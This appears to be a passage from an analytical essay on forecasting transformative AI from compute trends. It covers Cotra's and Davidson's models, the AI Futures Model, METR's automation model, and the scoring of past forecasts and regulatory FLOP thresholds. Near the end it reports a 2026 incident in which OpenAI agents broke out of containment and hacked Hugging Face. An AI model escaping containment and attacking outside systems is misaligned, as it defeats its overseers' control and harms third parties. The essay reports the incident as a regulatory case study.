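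The last figure is more than the world economy produces. Once developers run out of ways to increase their share, training compute can't keep growing 5× a year unless AI makes the economy grow far faster. Even sustaining the current growth in chip sales would require about $8 trillion in 2030, around a quarter of today's US GDP.

The companies paying for the chips are close to the limit of what they can fund from their operations. According to Epoch AI, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point they have to borrow, sell shares or use savings. Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But lenders will eventually want to see revenue on a similar scale to the spending, and Li and Bye expect the leading developers to earn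 about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027.

A halt in the growth of chip spending after 2026 would delay the 10^29 FLOP training run described at the start of this section by only about a year and a half. That run needs a company with 55 million H100-equivalents, which is 16% of the world's stock at the end of 2028 if sales keep growing 2.5× a year. If spending stays flat after 2026 and only price-performance improves, the world's stock would reach its projected end-of-2028 size in the spring of 2030.

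## Combining the estimates into a probability distribution

A compute forecast eventually has to produce a date, or preferably a probability for each date. If a forecaster knew the requirement exactly and effective compute grew at a steady rate, one formula would be enough:

```
years to wait = ln(requirement ÷ largest run so far) ÷ ln(growth in effective compute per year)
```

Every input is uncertain, so most published models run some version of this calculation many times with different inputs. Seeing how a single run behaves first makes these models easier to understand.

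### One example, many dates

Suppose a system requires 10^30 FLOP with the algorithms of mid-2025, and take the estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, released then, as the largest run. Scott Alexander's review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* supplies two growth rates. By Epoch AI's numbers, effective compute has grown about 10.7× a year, with 3.6× coming from physical compute and 3× from algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6× in total:

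```
ln(10^30 ÷ (5 × 10^26)) ÷ ln(10.7) = 7.6 ÷ 2.37 ≈ 3.2 years
ln(10^30 ÷ (5 × 10^26)) ÷ ln(3.6)  = 7.6 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 5.9 years
```

(The figure 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. A forecaster who used the measured growth in physical compute and forgot about algorithms would get the same slow forecast.)

The table repeats the calculation for a requirement of 10^33 and for some other assumptions. All the figures are years from mid-2025:

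| Assumption | 10^30 at 10.7× | 10^30 at 3.6× | 10^33 at 10.7× | 10^33 at 3.6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth from 5 × 10^26 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 11.3 |
| Steady growth from 10^26 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 12.6 |
| From 5 × 10^26, slower after 2030 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 17.2 |
| From 10^26, slower after 2030 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 19.7 |
| From 5 × 10^26, AI speeds up the last stretch | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 8.6 |

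The rows that start from 10^26 show the case where the estimate for Grok 4 was five times too high. In the slowdown rows, growth halves on a logarithmic scale at the end of 2030, so 10.7× becomes 3.3× and 3.6× becomes 1.9×. In the last row, AI's help with research doubles the pace, again on a logarithmic scale, over the final three orders of magnitude.

Ranked by how far they move the date, the assumptions come out like this:

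- The requirement. Raising it a thousandfold adds 2.9 years at the fast growth rate and 5.4 at the slow one.
- The growth rate, which is nearly tied with the requirement. Using 3.6× instead of 10.7× adds 2.7 years for the lower requirement and 5.2 for the higher one.
- The slowdown after 2030. It adds nothing if the system arrives before then, and 5.8 years in the slowest case that starts from Grok 4's estimate.
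- The speedup from AI, which saves between 1.5 and 2.7 years.
- The baseline. A fivefold error adds 0.7 to 1.3 years with steady growth, though such an error often distorts the measured growth rate too.

The ranking depends on the range tested. A thousandfold range for the requirement is modest, given that Cotra's anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude adds about one year at a growth rate of 10.7× a year and 1.8 years at 3.6× a year, so her full range spans 13 years at the fast rate and 23 at the slow one.

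The assumptions also compound, because a high requirement or slow growth pushes the date past 2030, when the slowdown delays it further. One forecaster might choose a requirement of 10^30 and a growth rate of 10.7×, and expect the system in autumn 2028. Another might choose 10^33 and 3.6×, doubt the estimate for Grok 4, assume a slowdown, and expect the system in early 2045. If the second forecaster raises the requirement to 10^35, the date becomes 2052. The two could disagree this much after reading the same papers, because no paper measures the requirement or the growth rate after 2030.

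Algorithmic progress can also enter the calculation twice. Two forecasters who start from a requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms must first adjust it for progress since then. Five years of progress at 3× a year lowers it to about 10^32 FLOP, while five years at 1.3× lowers it only to 8 × 10^33. Their requirements therefore differ more than sixtyfold before they forecast any future progress.

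### Cotra's calculation

Cotra's 2020 model replaces the single requirement with a weighted mixture of the distributions from her anchors. It then works out how much computation a developer could afford in each year, using three trends that Epoch AI's guide to her report describes:

- Better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
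- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by about six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the country with the largest economy. She based this cap on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

The probability for a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the amount of computation developers can afford that year. As a rough illustration, suppose each anchor's requirement is exactly its median. Once developers can afford the equivalent of 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, they can meet the requirements of the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors. These anchors have a combined weight of 35% in Cotra's report and 30% in Epoch AI's guide, which gives the short-horizon anchor less weight. At 10^35 FLOP, the medium-horizon anchor adds another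 30%. The real curve is much smoother because each anchor covers many orders of magnitude.

The full model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

The curve flattens late in the century partly because her model assumes slowdowns. With the middle of her range for algorithmic progress, the three trends multiply to about 2.5× a year after 2025, so each order of magnitude takes about two and a half years. (Alexander reports 3.6×, presumably because his figure includes the rapid growth in spending that she expected before 2025.) Once spending reaches its cap, growth falls to roughly 1.7× a year plus whatever economic growth adds, and each order of magnitude takes about four years. The price of computation would stop falling after about fifty years. The curve also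 stays below 100% because she reserved 10% of the probability for the chance that every anchor was too low.

Cotra thought the model probably overestimated the chance of transformative AI for early dates, since it leaves out obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated it for late ones, since researchers would have had time to find other routes to transformative AI. When she released the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that she had worked mostly on the structure and that the numbers were still changing.

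Cotra spent the least time on algorithmic progress and relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can test methods directly on a narrow benchmark but can't yet test how well those methods train a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in several areas, such as vision, language and movement. These arguments are reasonable, though she said other people might adjust in the opposite direction. By 2022 she had moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040.

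One reader of the announcement argued that every forecast should start from Cotra's framework, instead of averaging it with other models, because it assumes very little. For example, someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can raise the requirement and replace the algorithmic trend with a trend in data collection. Because the framework can accommodate nearly any view, it is useful for organizing a disagreement but does little to settle which view is right.

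### Letting AI speed up its own development

In Cotra's model, growth in the years before transformative AI doesn't depend on how capable AI has become. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop, as described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Davidson took the training requirement from the biological anchors, then divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. As effective compute rises, AI can do more of these tasks. This increases the research effort, which raises effective compute further. The main new input is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them.

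Alexander reports that the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043, while the AI Futures Project gives 2040 for Davidson's own settings. Epoch AI later built GATE, a similar model that also includes effects on the wider economy and gives 2034 with its median settings. Alexander also reports that John Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's newer growth figures into Davidson's model.

A small model by METR's Thomas Kwa shows how the loop works. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its central equation is:

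```
S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S = software efficiency, and S′ = how fast it rises
L = human research labor
f = share of research tasks that AI can do
C = compute
α, ζ = returns to labor and to compute
β = how quickly further improvements get harder
```

People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI does 90% of the tasks, the remaining 10% get ten times as much human labor, and at 99% the remaining 1% get a hundred times as much. Research speeds up by much less, because α, the exponent on labor, is only about 0.2 in the middle of Kwa's range. A hundredfold increase in labor then speeds up research about 2.5 times (100^0.2). Improvements also get harder to find as software gets more efficient. With β at 0.65, software that is already 100 times as efficient needs 20 times as much research (100^0.65) to keep improving at the same rate.

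The share of tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa assumed it was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. Starting from one third, his equation for the curve gives the increase in effective compute needed to reach 99%:

```
increase needed = 198^(1/v)

v = how quickly extra effective compute turns into automation

1/v = 1.5: 198^1.5 ≈ 2,800×
1/v = 4.2: 198^4.2 ≈ 4.4 billion×
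```

Those are the ends of his range for 1/v, which spans six orders of magnitude. The model still contains an unknown compute requirement, now expressed as v, although it doesn't refer to brains or scaling laws. At his initial growth rates of 5× a year for software and 2.6× for compute, the first gap would close in about three years and the second in almost nine, ignoring the feedback and any slowdown in compute growth after 2029.

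His median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032. A high β or a high 1/v delays it most, while the relative importance of labor and compute hardly matters because both grow so fast. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. That conclusion seems too strong for a model he built in about fifteen hours, largely from educated guesses. He draws each parameter from a range with fixed ends, so values outside the range have zero probability. He also thinks testing the model on earlier data probably isn't feasible, because AI did little of the research before 2025.

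### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which also wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published its current model in December 2025. The model estimates the requirement from trends in AI performance, which the group thinks have become better evidence than comparisons with the brain. The original version extended METR's time horizons until they were long enough for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Compute, human labor and AI's own contribution determine how quickly the horizons reach that length.

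The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also has better "research taste" than people, meaning better judgment about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. The third stage covers whether such systems can keep improving themselves. In the median case, improvements in taste alone don't cause runaway growth, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

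The predicted date of the Automated Coder depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. According to METR, changing the parameter for this alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, expected the doublings to get easier. When he assumed they don't, his date moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster recent trend, it moved back to 2030.

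Rebuilding the model mattered more than new evidence did. The AI 2027 model had put a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, in January 2027 with the median settings of Eli Lifland, another of the authors. The new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year change roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
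| New parameter estimates, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input | 1 year |

Part of the first change came from fixing a bug, and part from recognizing that software improvements get harder to find. The same people, using mostly the same data, had produced estimates five years apart.

Forecasts then moved earlier again. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses revenue. The other, their favorite, uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. They assume that the gain above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

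```
months to wait = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

5 × log2((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months
```

These are Kokotajlo's medians, and they give about May 2028. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change | Months to wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift needed is 32×, as in the full model | 25 |
| Gain doubles every 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest | 15 |
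| Uplift now is 1.2× | 33 |
| Uplift now is 1.04× | 44 |

The last two rows use the two ends of the range from a METR study. METR thinks this range was biased downward because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The choice of target makes little difference, since growth this fast covers the gap between targets in four months. With time horizons, by contrast, it isn't clear that any finite length would be enough.

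The methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found mildly encouraging. This agreement is weak confirmation because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored numbers that fit their existing views.

In November, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace changed the forecasts much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress.

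One of their methods keeps only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Among those, the median date for the researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence, but here it discards nearly all the simulations, so the result depends on a few extreme ones from a part of the distribution that the forecasters had little reason to check carefully. Adding the condition that the speedup was only 1.2 in May makes the dates later.

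The result also depends on how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI caused. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute implies a share of about 44%, which would reduce the multiplier to about 1.4. The filter would then keep a different and probably slower set of futures.

### Whether the distribution is wide enough

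Marius Hobbhahn criticized Cotra's model as overconfident because it used single values for trends such as the halving time of compute prices and the rate of algorithmic progress. In the example above, if the requirement is equally likely to be 10^30 or 10^33 and growth is fixed at 3.6×, the system arrives in 2031 or 2036 and has no chance of arriving before 2031. If growth is instead equally likely to be 3.6× or 10.7×, there is a 25% chance that the system arrives by the end of 2028.

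In Cotra's defense, her distribution was already very wide, from 10% by 2031 to less than 90% by 2100, and readers could change the inputs themselves. But changing an input only produces another forecast, and the published probabilities still don't include the uncertainty about that input. Alexander notes that she gave less than a 10% chance of advanced AI arriving by the dates many forecasters now consider most likely. Hobbhahn correctly expected faster algorithmic progress, though he had two more years of data.

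Newer models also draw the growth parameters from distributions. METR's model draws most of its underlying assumptions independently, which can make the result too narrow because slow draws for some inputs tend to cancel out fast draws for others. If three inputs each have an even chance of being slow, all three are slow in one case out of eight when they are independent, but in half of cases when they are always slow or fast together. A shortage of money could easily slow chips, experiments and algorithms at once. The AI Futures Model links some of its parameters, such as those for progress in coding and in research taste.

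The forecasters also adjust the model's results by judgment. In December 2025, Lifland moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead lowered the model's chance by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its chance by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Both changes make the forecast later. Kokotajlo's December adjustment, which left the median alone and added probability at both ends, seems safer when the direction of the errors is unknown.

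nostalgebraist had a different complaint, that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Alexander replies that the model depends on this in the way any forecast depends on background assumptions, and that it still did useful work in turning the assumption into dates. But nostalgebraist had added, almost in passing, that her estimate of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers. That input turned out to matter most. If Cotra's 1.3× a year for algorithms becomes 3× and nothing else changes, total growth rises from 3.6× to 8.3×:

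```
10^33 at 3.6×:  11.3 years
10^33 at 8.3×:   6.9 years
10^33 at 10.7×:  6.1 years
```

This one correction closes more than four fifths of the gap between the slow and fast forecasts. Alexander also argues that the choice between horizon lengths barely matters next to errors of this kind. He is right about using only Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, which would hardly change her median because that anchor was already near the middle. But using only the short or long horizon would change the requirement by a factor of about 3,000 with the medians in Cotra's report, or about 300 with those in Epoch AI's guide. In the example, a factor of 1,000 matters about as much as the whole error in the growth rate.

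A forecaster can find such inputs in advance by varying each one across its plausible range while holding the others fixed, then varying pairs of inputs together, because a slowdown may have little effect unless the requirement is also high. This works only if the ranges cover the real uncertainty. Halving times of two to three years imply algorithmic progress of 1.26× to 1.41× a year, and testing only that range would have made algorithmic progress look unimportant.

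### Multiplying the steps

A very different way of combining estimates is to list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for AI that can perform nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, including physical work:

| Step, by 2043 | Probability if the other steps go well |
|---|---|
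| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Good, cheap robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70% |
| AI-caused delay doesn't stop it | 90% |
| War doesn't stop it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't stop it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't stop it | 95% |
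| All ten | 0.4% |

Listing the steps is useful because compute models usually leave out robots, wars and regulation. But a long list tends to produce a low probability even when each step is likely. If each of ten steps had an 80% chance, all ten would succeed only 11% of the time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this, and say the method is fair as long as forecasters don't overlook alternative routes and estimate each probability assuming that the earlier steps succeeded.

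The second condition is hard to satisfy, because each success should raise the odds of the next one. Imagine a 20% chance that advanced AI is fairly easy, in which case each of five technical steps has a 90% chance. Otherwise it is hard, and each step has a 30% chance:

```
chance of any one step:         0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%
steps treated as independent:   0.42^5 ≈ 1.3%
correct answer:                 0.2 × 0.9^5 + 0.8 × 0.3^5 ≈ 12%
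```

Treating the steps as independent makes the answer nine times too low. The chance of the fifth step succeeding rises from 42% to 87% once the first four have succeeded, because by then the world is almost certainly the easy one. Few people would raise their estimate that much by intuition.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to make such adjustments. They assumed that a world on course for this kind of AI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's, and would also face higher risks of war and regulation. But they may not have adjusted enough. If AI could already do most human work for under $25 an hour, investors would have a very strong incentive to build more chips, so 46% seems low for that step.

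The running cost contributes most to the low total. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure, though they allow that AI might need much less. GPT-5 has since done some hour-long programming tasks for $1 to $10, which is evidence that the 16% estimate was too low, at least for work of that kind. But increasing that estimate to 80% would raise the total to only 2%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

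The last five probabilities also need to account for timing, because a war in 2040 can't prevent something that happened in 2032. Together, these five steps have a 38% chance of going well through 2043. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance by 2043 without interruptions and accepts the 38% would get about 30%. If most of the 80% falls before 2035, the reduction should be smaller, because there are fewer years in which something could go wrong. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they need this kind of adjustment before anyone uses them to plan purchases of chips or power.

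## Scoring past forecasts

Anyone can check the inputs to a forecast that predicts transformative AI in 2050 long before the outcome is known. By 2025 there were five years of data to compare with Cotra's 2020 assumptions about spending, chip prices and algorithms.

A forecast's headline date is a poor test by itself, because errors in the forecast's components can cancel. Suppose that in 2020 someone had expected algorithms to improve 1.3× a year and the physical compute of the largest runs to grow 8.2× a year. Effective compute would then grow 10.7× a year, which matches Epoch AI's figures, so the date would look very accurate. But physical compute actually grew 3.6× a year, so a chipmaker who planned around this forecast would have expected training runs about 60 times too large after five years.

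### Cotra and Davidson

John Crox made an input-by-input comparison for Davidson's model in 2025, and most of it applies to Cotra's as well. He took the measured values from Epoch AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports the main results:

| | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 2.8× a year | 3.6× a year |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× a year | 3× a year |
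| Effective compute | 3.6× a year | 10.7× a year |

(The 2.8× is 3.6× divided by 1.3×.) Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centers. They left out the length of training runs. Frontier runs have lengthened about 1.4× a year since 2020, which is enough to explain the whole gap in physical compute.

Growth rates multiply, so logarithms show how much each input contributed to the error:

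```
algorithms:       ln(3 ÷ 1.3) ÷ ln(10.7 ÷ 3.6)   ≈ 77%
physical compute: ln(3.6 ÷ 2.8) ÷ ln(10.7 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 23%
```

Alexander attributes the error in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress to the choice of task. Later research found that the apparent rate of progress can vary tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones. Cotra relied on a study of how much compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet's performance, and matching it was an easy task by 2019.

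The study's rate of about 1.7× a year was too low, and Cotra deliberately chose an even lower one. That adjustment accounts for almost a third of the error in this input. Using the study's rate would have made her estimate of the algorithmic gain over five years about 3.6 times as large.

Cotra warned readers that she had done little research on algorithmic progress. But according to Rose Hadshar, who compared Cotra's inputs with other people's, Cotra thought her forecasts of chip prices were the most likely to be "knowably mistaken". Those forecasts turned out to be among the better ones. A forecaster's doubts are useful for deciding which inputs to check, but they can be about the wrong input.

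When Crox put newer numbers into Davidson's model, it gave about 2030. Alexander attributes this to the corrected growth rates, and thinks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. But Crox also changed the requirement. Davidson's model had assumed that full automation needs 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Crox lowered this to 2 × 10^32, because he guessed that the AI of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks:

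| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Newer growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The 2030 figure is an average over three scenarios that change both the growth rates and the compute requirement. Changing the growth rates alone brings the date forward by five or six years. The rest of the improvement depends on a guess about the requirement, and nobody can score that guess yet. The rerun is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that the original model needed only better growth rates.

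### Errors in the measurements

The "measured" growth rates are themselves outside estimates. After McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, as IT之家 reports, it became more plausible that some recent estimates of training compute are several times too high. If the newest estimates in a five-year series were all five times too high, the scores would change:

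```
physical compute: 3.6 ÷ 5^(1/5) ≈ 2.6× a year  (forecast 2.8×)
algorithms:       3.0 × 5^(1/5) ≈ 4.1× a year  (forecast 1.3×)
```

The second line assumes the models are as capable as before, so better algorithms must make up for the missing compute. Cotra's and Davidson's forecast of physical compute would then be slightly too high instead of too low, and their forecast of algorithmic progress would be even further off.

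This is an extreme case, since the disclosure covers one company and a later year. But it shows that the error in algorithmic progress would remain after any plausible correction, while the error in physical compute is small enough that better data could reverse it.

Cotra forecast when a developer would finish a training run of a given size, and she expected a delay before the public heard about it. Anyone who scores her forecast against published models will therefore tend to underestimate how much compute developers were using at the time.

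### A fast trend and a predicted slowdown

As a forecast, the 3.4-month doubling time that Amodei and Hernandez reported in 2018 failed almost at once. AlphaGo Zero, the last large system in their data, dates from October 2017. Extending the trend to May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, gives:

```
1.6 × 10^23 × 2^(31/3.4) ≈ 9 × 10^25 FLOP
```

GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 300 times less than the extrapolation predicted. Anyone who had checked the extrapolation against GPT-3 could have dropped it within three years. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, in July 2025, the compute used in the largest training runs grew only about 2.8× a year, compared with 11.5× in the original data.

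In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser argued that the trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months was unsustainable because of its cost, the supply of chips and the difficulty of engineering such large runs. The arithmetic supports them on cost. At that rate, compute grows 11.5× a year. If the computation a dollar buys grows by 49% a year, the cost of a run grows 7.7× a year, and a run that starts at $5 million reaches $1 trillion in six years.

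They were right about that trend, but it had already ended. The slower growth of the early 2020s continued for at least three more years. Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in April 2022, and the estimate for Grok 4 is 200 times higher, or about 5.1× growth a year. Someone who took their paper as a reason to expect a further slowdown from 2022 onward would have been badly wrong.

The reasons given for expecting a slowdown could still prove right, since Epoch AI puts recent growth in chip sales at only 2.5× a year and the money for much faster growth will be hard to find. But a slowdown forecast can be scored properly only if it gives a growth rate and a year. Without these, its supporters can always say that the slowdown is still coming.

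### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked more specific questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Three of the questions correspond to inputs in Cotra's model: the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing speed, spending on the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy.

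Hadshar found that the superforecasters expected higher chip prices and lower spending than Cotra did, but faster algorithmic progress. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates already showed that some of the superforecasters' predictions for 2024 were inaccurate. These predictions were for the lowest price and the largest amount spent to date, so they could be proved wrong early only if they assumed too little change. Hadshar calls the errors striking because the superforecasters made their predictions two years after Cotra and for an earlier date.

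The forecasters moved in the right direction on algorithms. But a tournament can improve the forecast of a number without showing whether it was the right number to forecast. This question was about the same image task that had misled Cotra, so they could have answered it perfectly and still underestimated progress in language models.

Cotra's model gives much later dates with the superforecasters' inputs than with her own. Their inputs give a 35% chance that the compute for transformative AI is attainable by 2070, and 60% by 2100, while hers gave about 46% by 2050. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their slower forecasts for hardware and spending outweighed this. When asked directly, they gave even later dates. Their two least accurate inputs were the two that Cotra had forecast fairly well.

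### Dates for brain-equivalent hardware

Moravec and Kurzweil both forecast when cheap computers would match the brain. Moravec estimated that this would take 10^14 instructions per second and expected it in the 2020s. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for the brain, around 2023.

Dean's figure of $15,000 for owning an H100-equivalent in 2027 gives a rough test of both:

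| | Speed needed | Cost in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 per second | about $1,500 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 per second | about $300,000 |

Moravec's forecast from the 1990s was about right. Kurzweil predicted a price about 300 times too low. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, the computer he described will reach that price around 2041, 18 years late. He had expected the doubling time of computing power to keep shrinking, but it didn't.

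Neither forecast was much help in predicting AI. In his 1988 book, Moravec expected fast enough hardware to bring human-level AI by 2010, but it didn't. He was slightly pessimistic about hardware and far too optimistic about what would follow from it. Scoring him only on the date of human-level AI would wrongly suggest that he expected computers to improve too quickly.

### Counting models above a threshold

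Some laws apply to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in California's AI safety law, SB 53. Regulators therefore need to know how many models will pass these thresholds.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made a forecast in three steps. They first projected growth in all AI compute, giving Dean's estimate of 3.4× a year three times the weight of the 6.3× in historical data:

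```
0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1× a year
```

They then assigned 40% of the compute to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the historical pattern, with about 90% going to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. The 40% share seems far too high, since OpenAI's was roughly 7% in 2024. This may not matter much, because a constant error in the share affects the growth of training compute less than a change in the share would.

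Epoch AI published a count in mid-2025 that allows an early comparison. The forecasts are medians with 90% intervals:

| Training compute | Forecast, end of 2025 | Forecast, end of 2026 | Count, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) | 33, with 22 more possible |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 |

The forecast for 10^25 was on course. Epoch AI had counted 24 such models at the end of 2024, so nine more appeared in about half a year. Another nine would have brought the total to 42 by the end of 2025.

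The forecast for 10^26 looks somewhat high. The two models were Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4 brings the count to three, the bottom of the forecast interval for the end of 2025. Epoch AI called its estimate for Opus 4 speculative and thought the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25. If Opus 4 was below 10^26, like the later Claude models, the count falls to two.

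In early 2025 it was reasonable to expect Claude models to cross 10^26 soon. In its note to Willison that March, Anthropic said its future models would be much bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But most of its 2026 releases stayed below that threshold, which makes it harder to reach 24 models above it by the end of the year, though other developers may have released enough such models to compensate.

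Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar forecast of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high scenario. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within their 90% intervals. But they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, so this was not a test on new data. Some intervals were also wide. The interval for models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023 ran from 36 to 128, and the true count was 54.

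The counts are uncertain. Of the 33 models above 10^25, eight have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Another 12 have estimates no more than 2.2 times the threshold, and Epoch AI's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it infers compute from benchmark scores. Some of these estimates are based on better evidence than benchmark scores, but a few of the 12 models could easily be below the threshold.

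The count also depends on whether related models are counted separately. The mid-2025 list includes GPT-4o, o1 and o3 as separate models. The other Epoch AI forecast would count a reasoning model together with the model it was built on, which could reduce these three to one.

A systematic error in the compute estimates would matter much more. Kumar and Manning expect 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026, but only two above 10^27. If all the estimates behind their forecast were ten times too high, the right forecast for 10^26 would be two instead of 24.

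### What a wrong forecast costs a regulator

A regulator who overestimates how much compute future models will use will tend to set the threshold too high and miss capable models. This may already have happened in California. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. IT之家 reports that McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 FLOP limit. The law's conditions for reporting an incident may also have played a part, so a lower compute limit might not have made the incident reportable.

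Underestimating algorithmic progress leads to the same mistake. Suppose a regulator in 2023 worried about an ability that then took 10^26 FLOP, and wanted to know how much it would take three years later:

```
at 1.3× a year: 10^26 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP
at 3× a year:   10^26 ÷ 27  ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP
at 6× a year:   10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP
```

At Cotra's rate of progress, developing the ability in 2026 would still take well over the threshold of 10^25, but at either of the faster rates a developer could do it with less compute than the threshold.

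A threshold that is too low can also cause problems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that a limit of 10^25 FLOP could burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put leading models at 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the limit. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its frontier models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times the limit. The proposed limit is therefore much closer to the frontier than Sacks thought, though his concern about smaller developers still stands.

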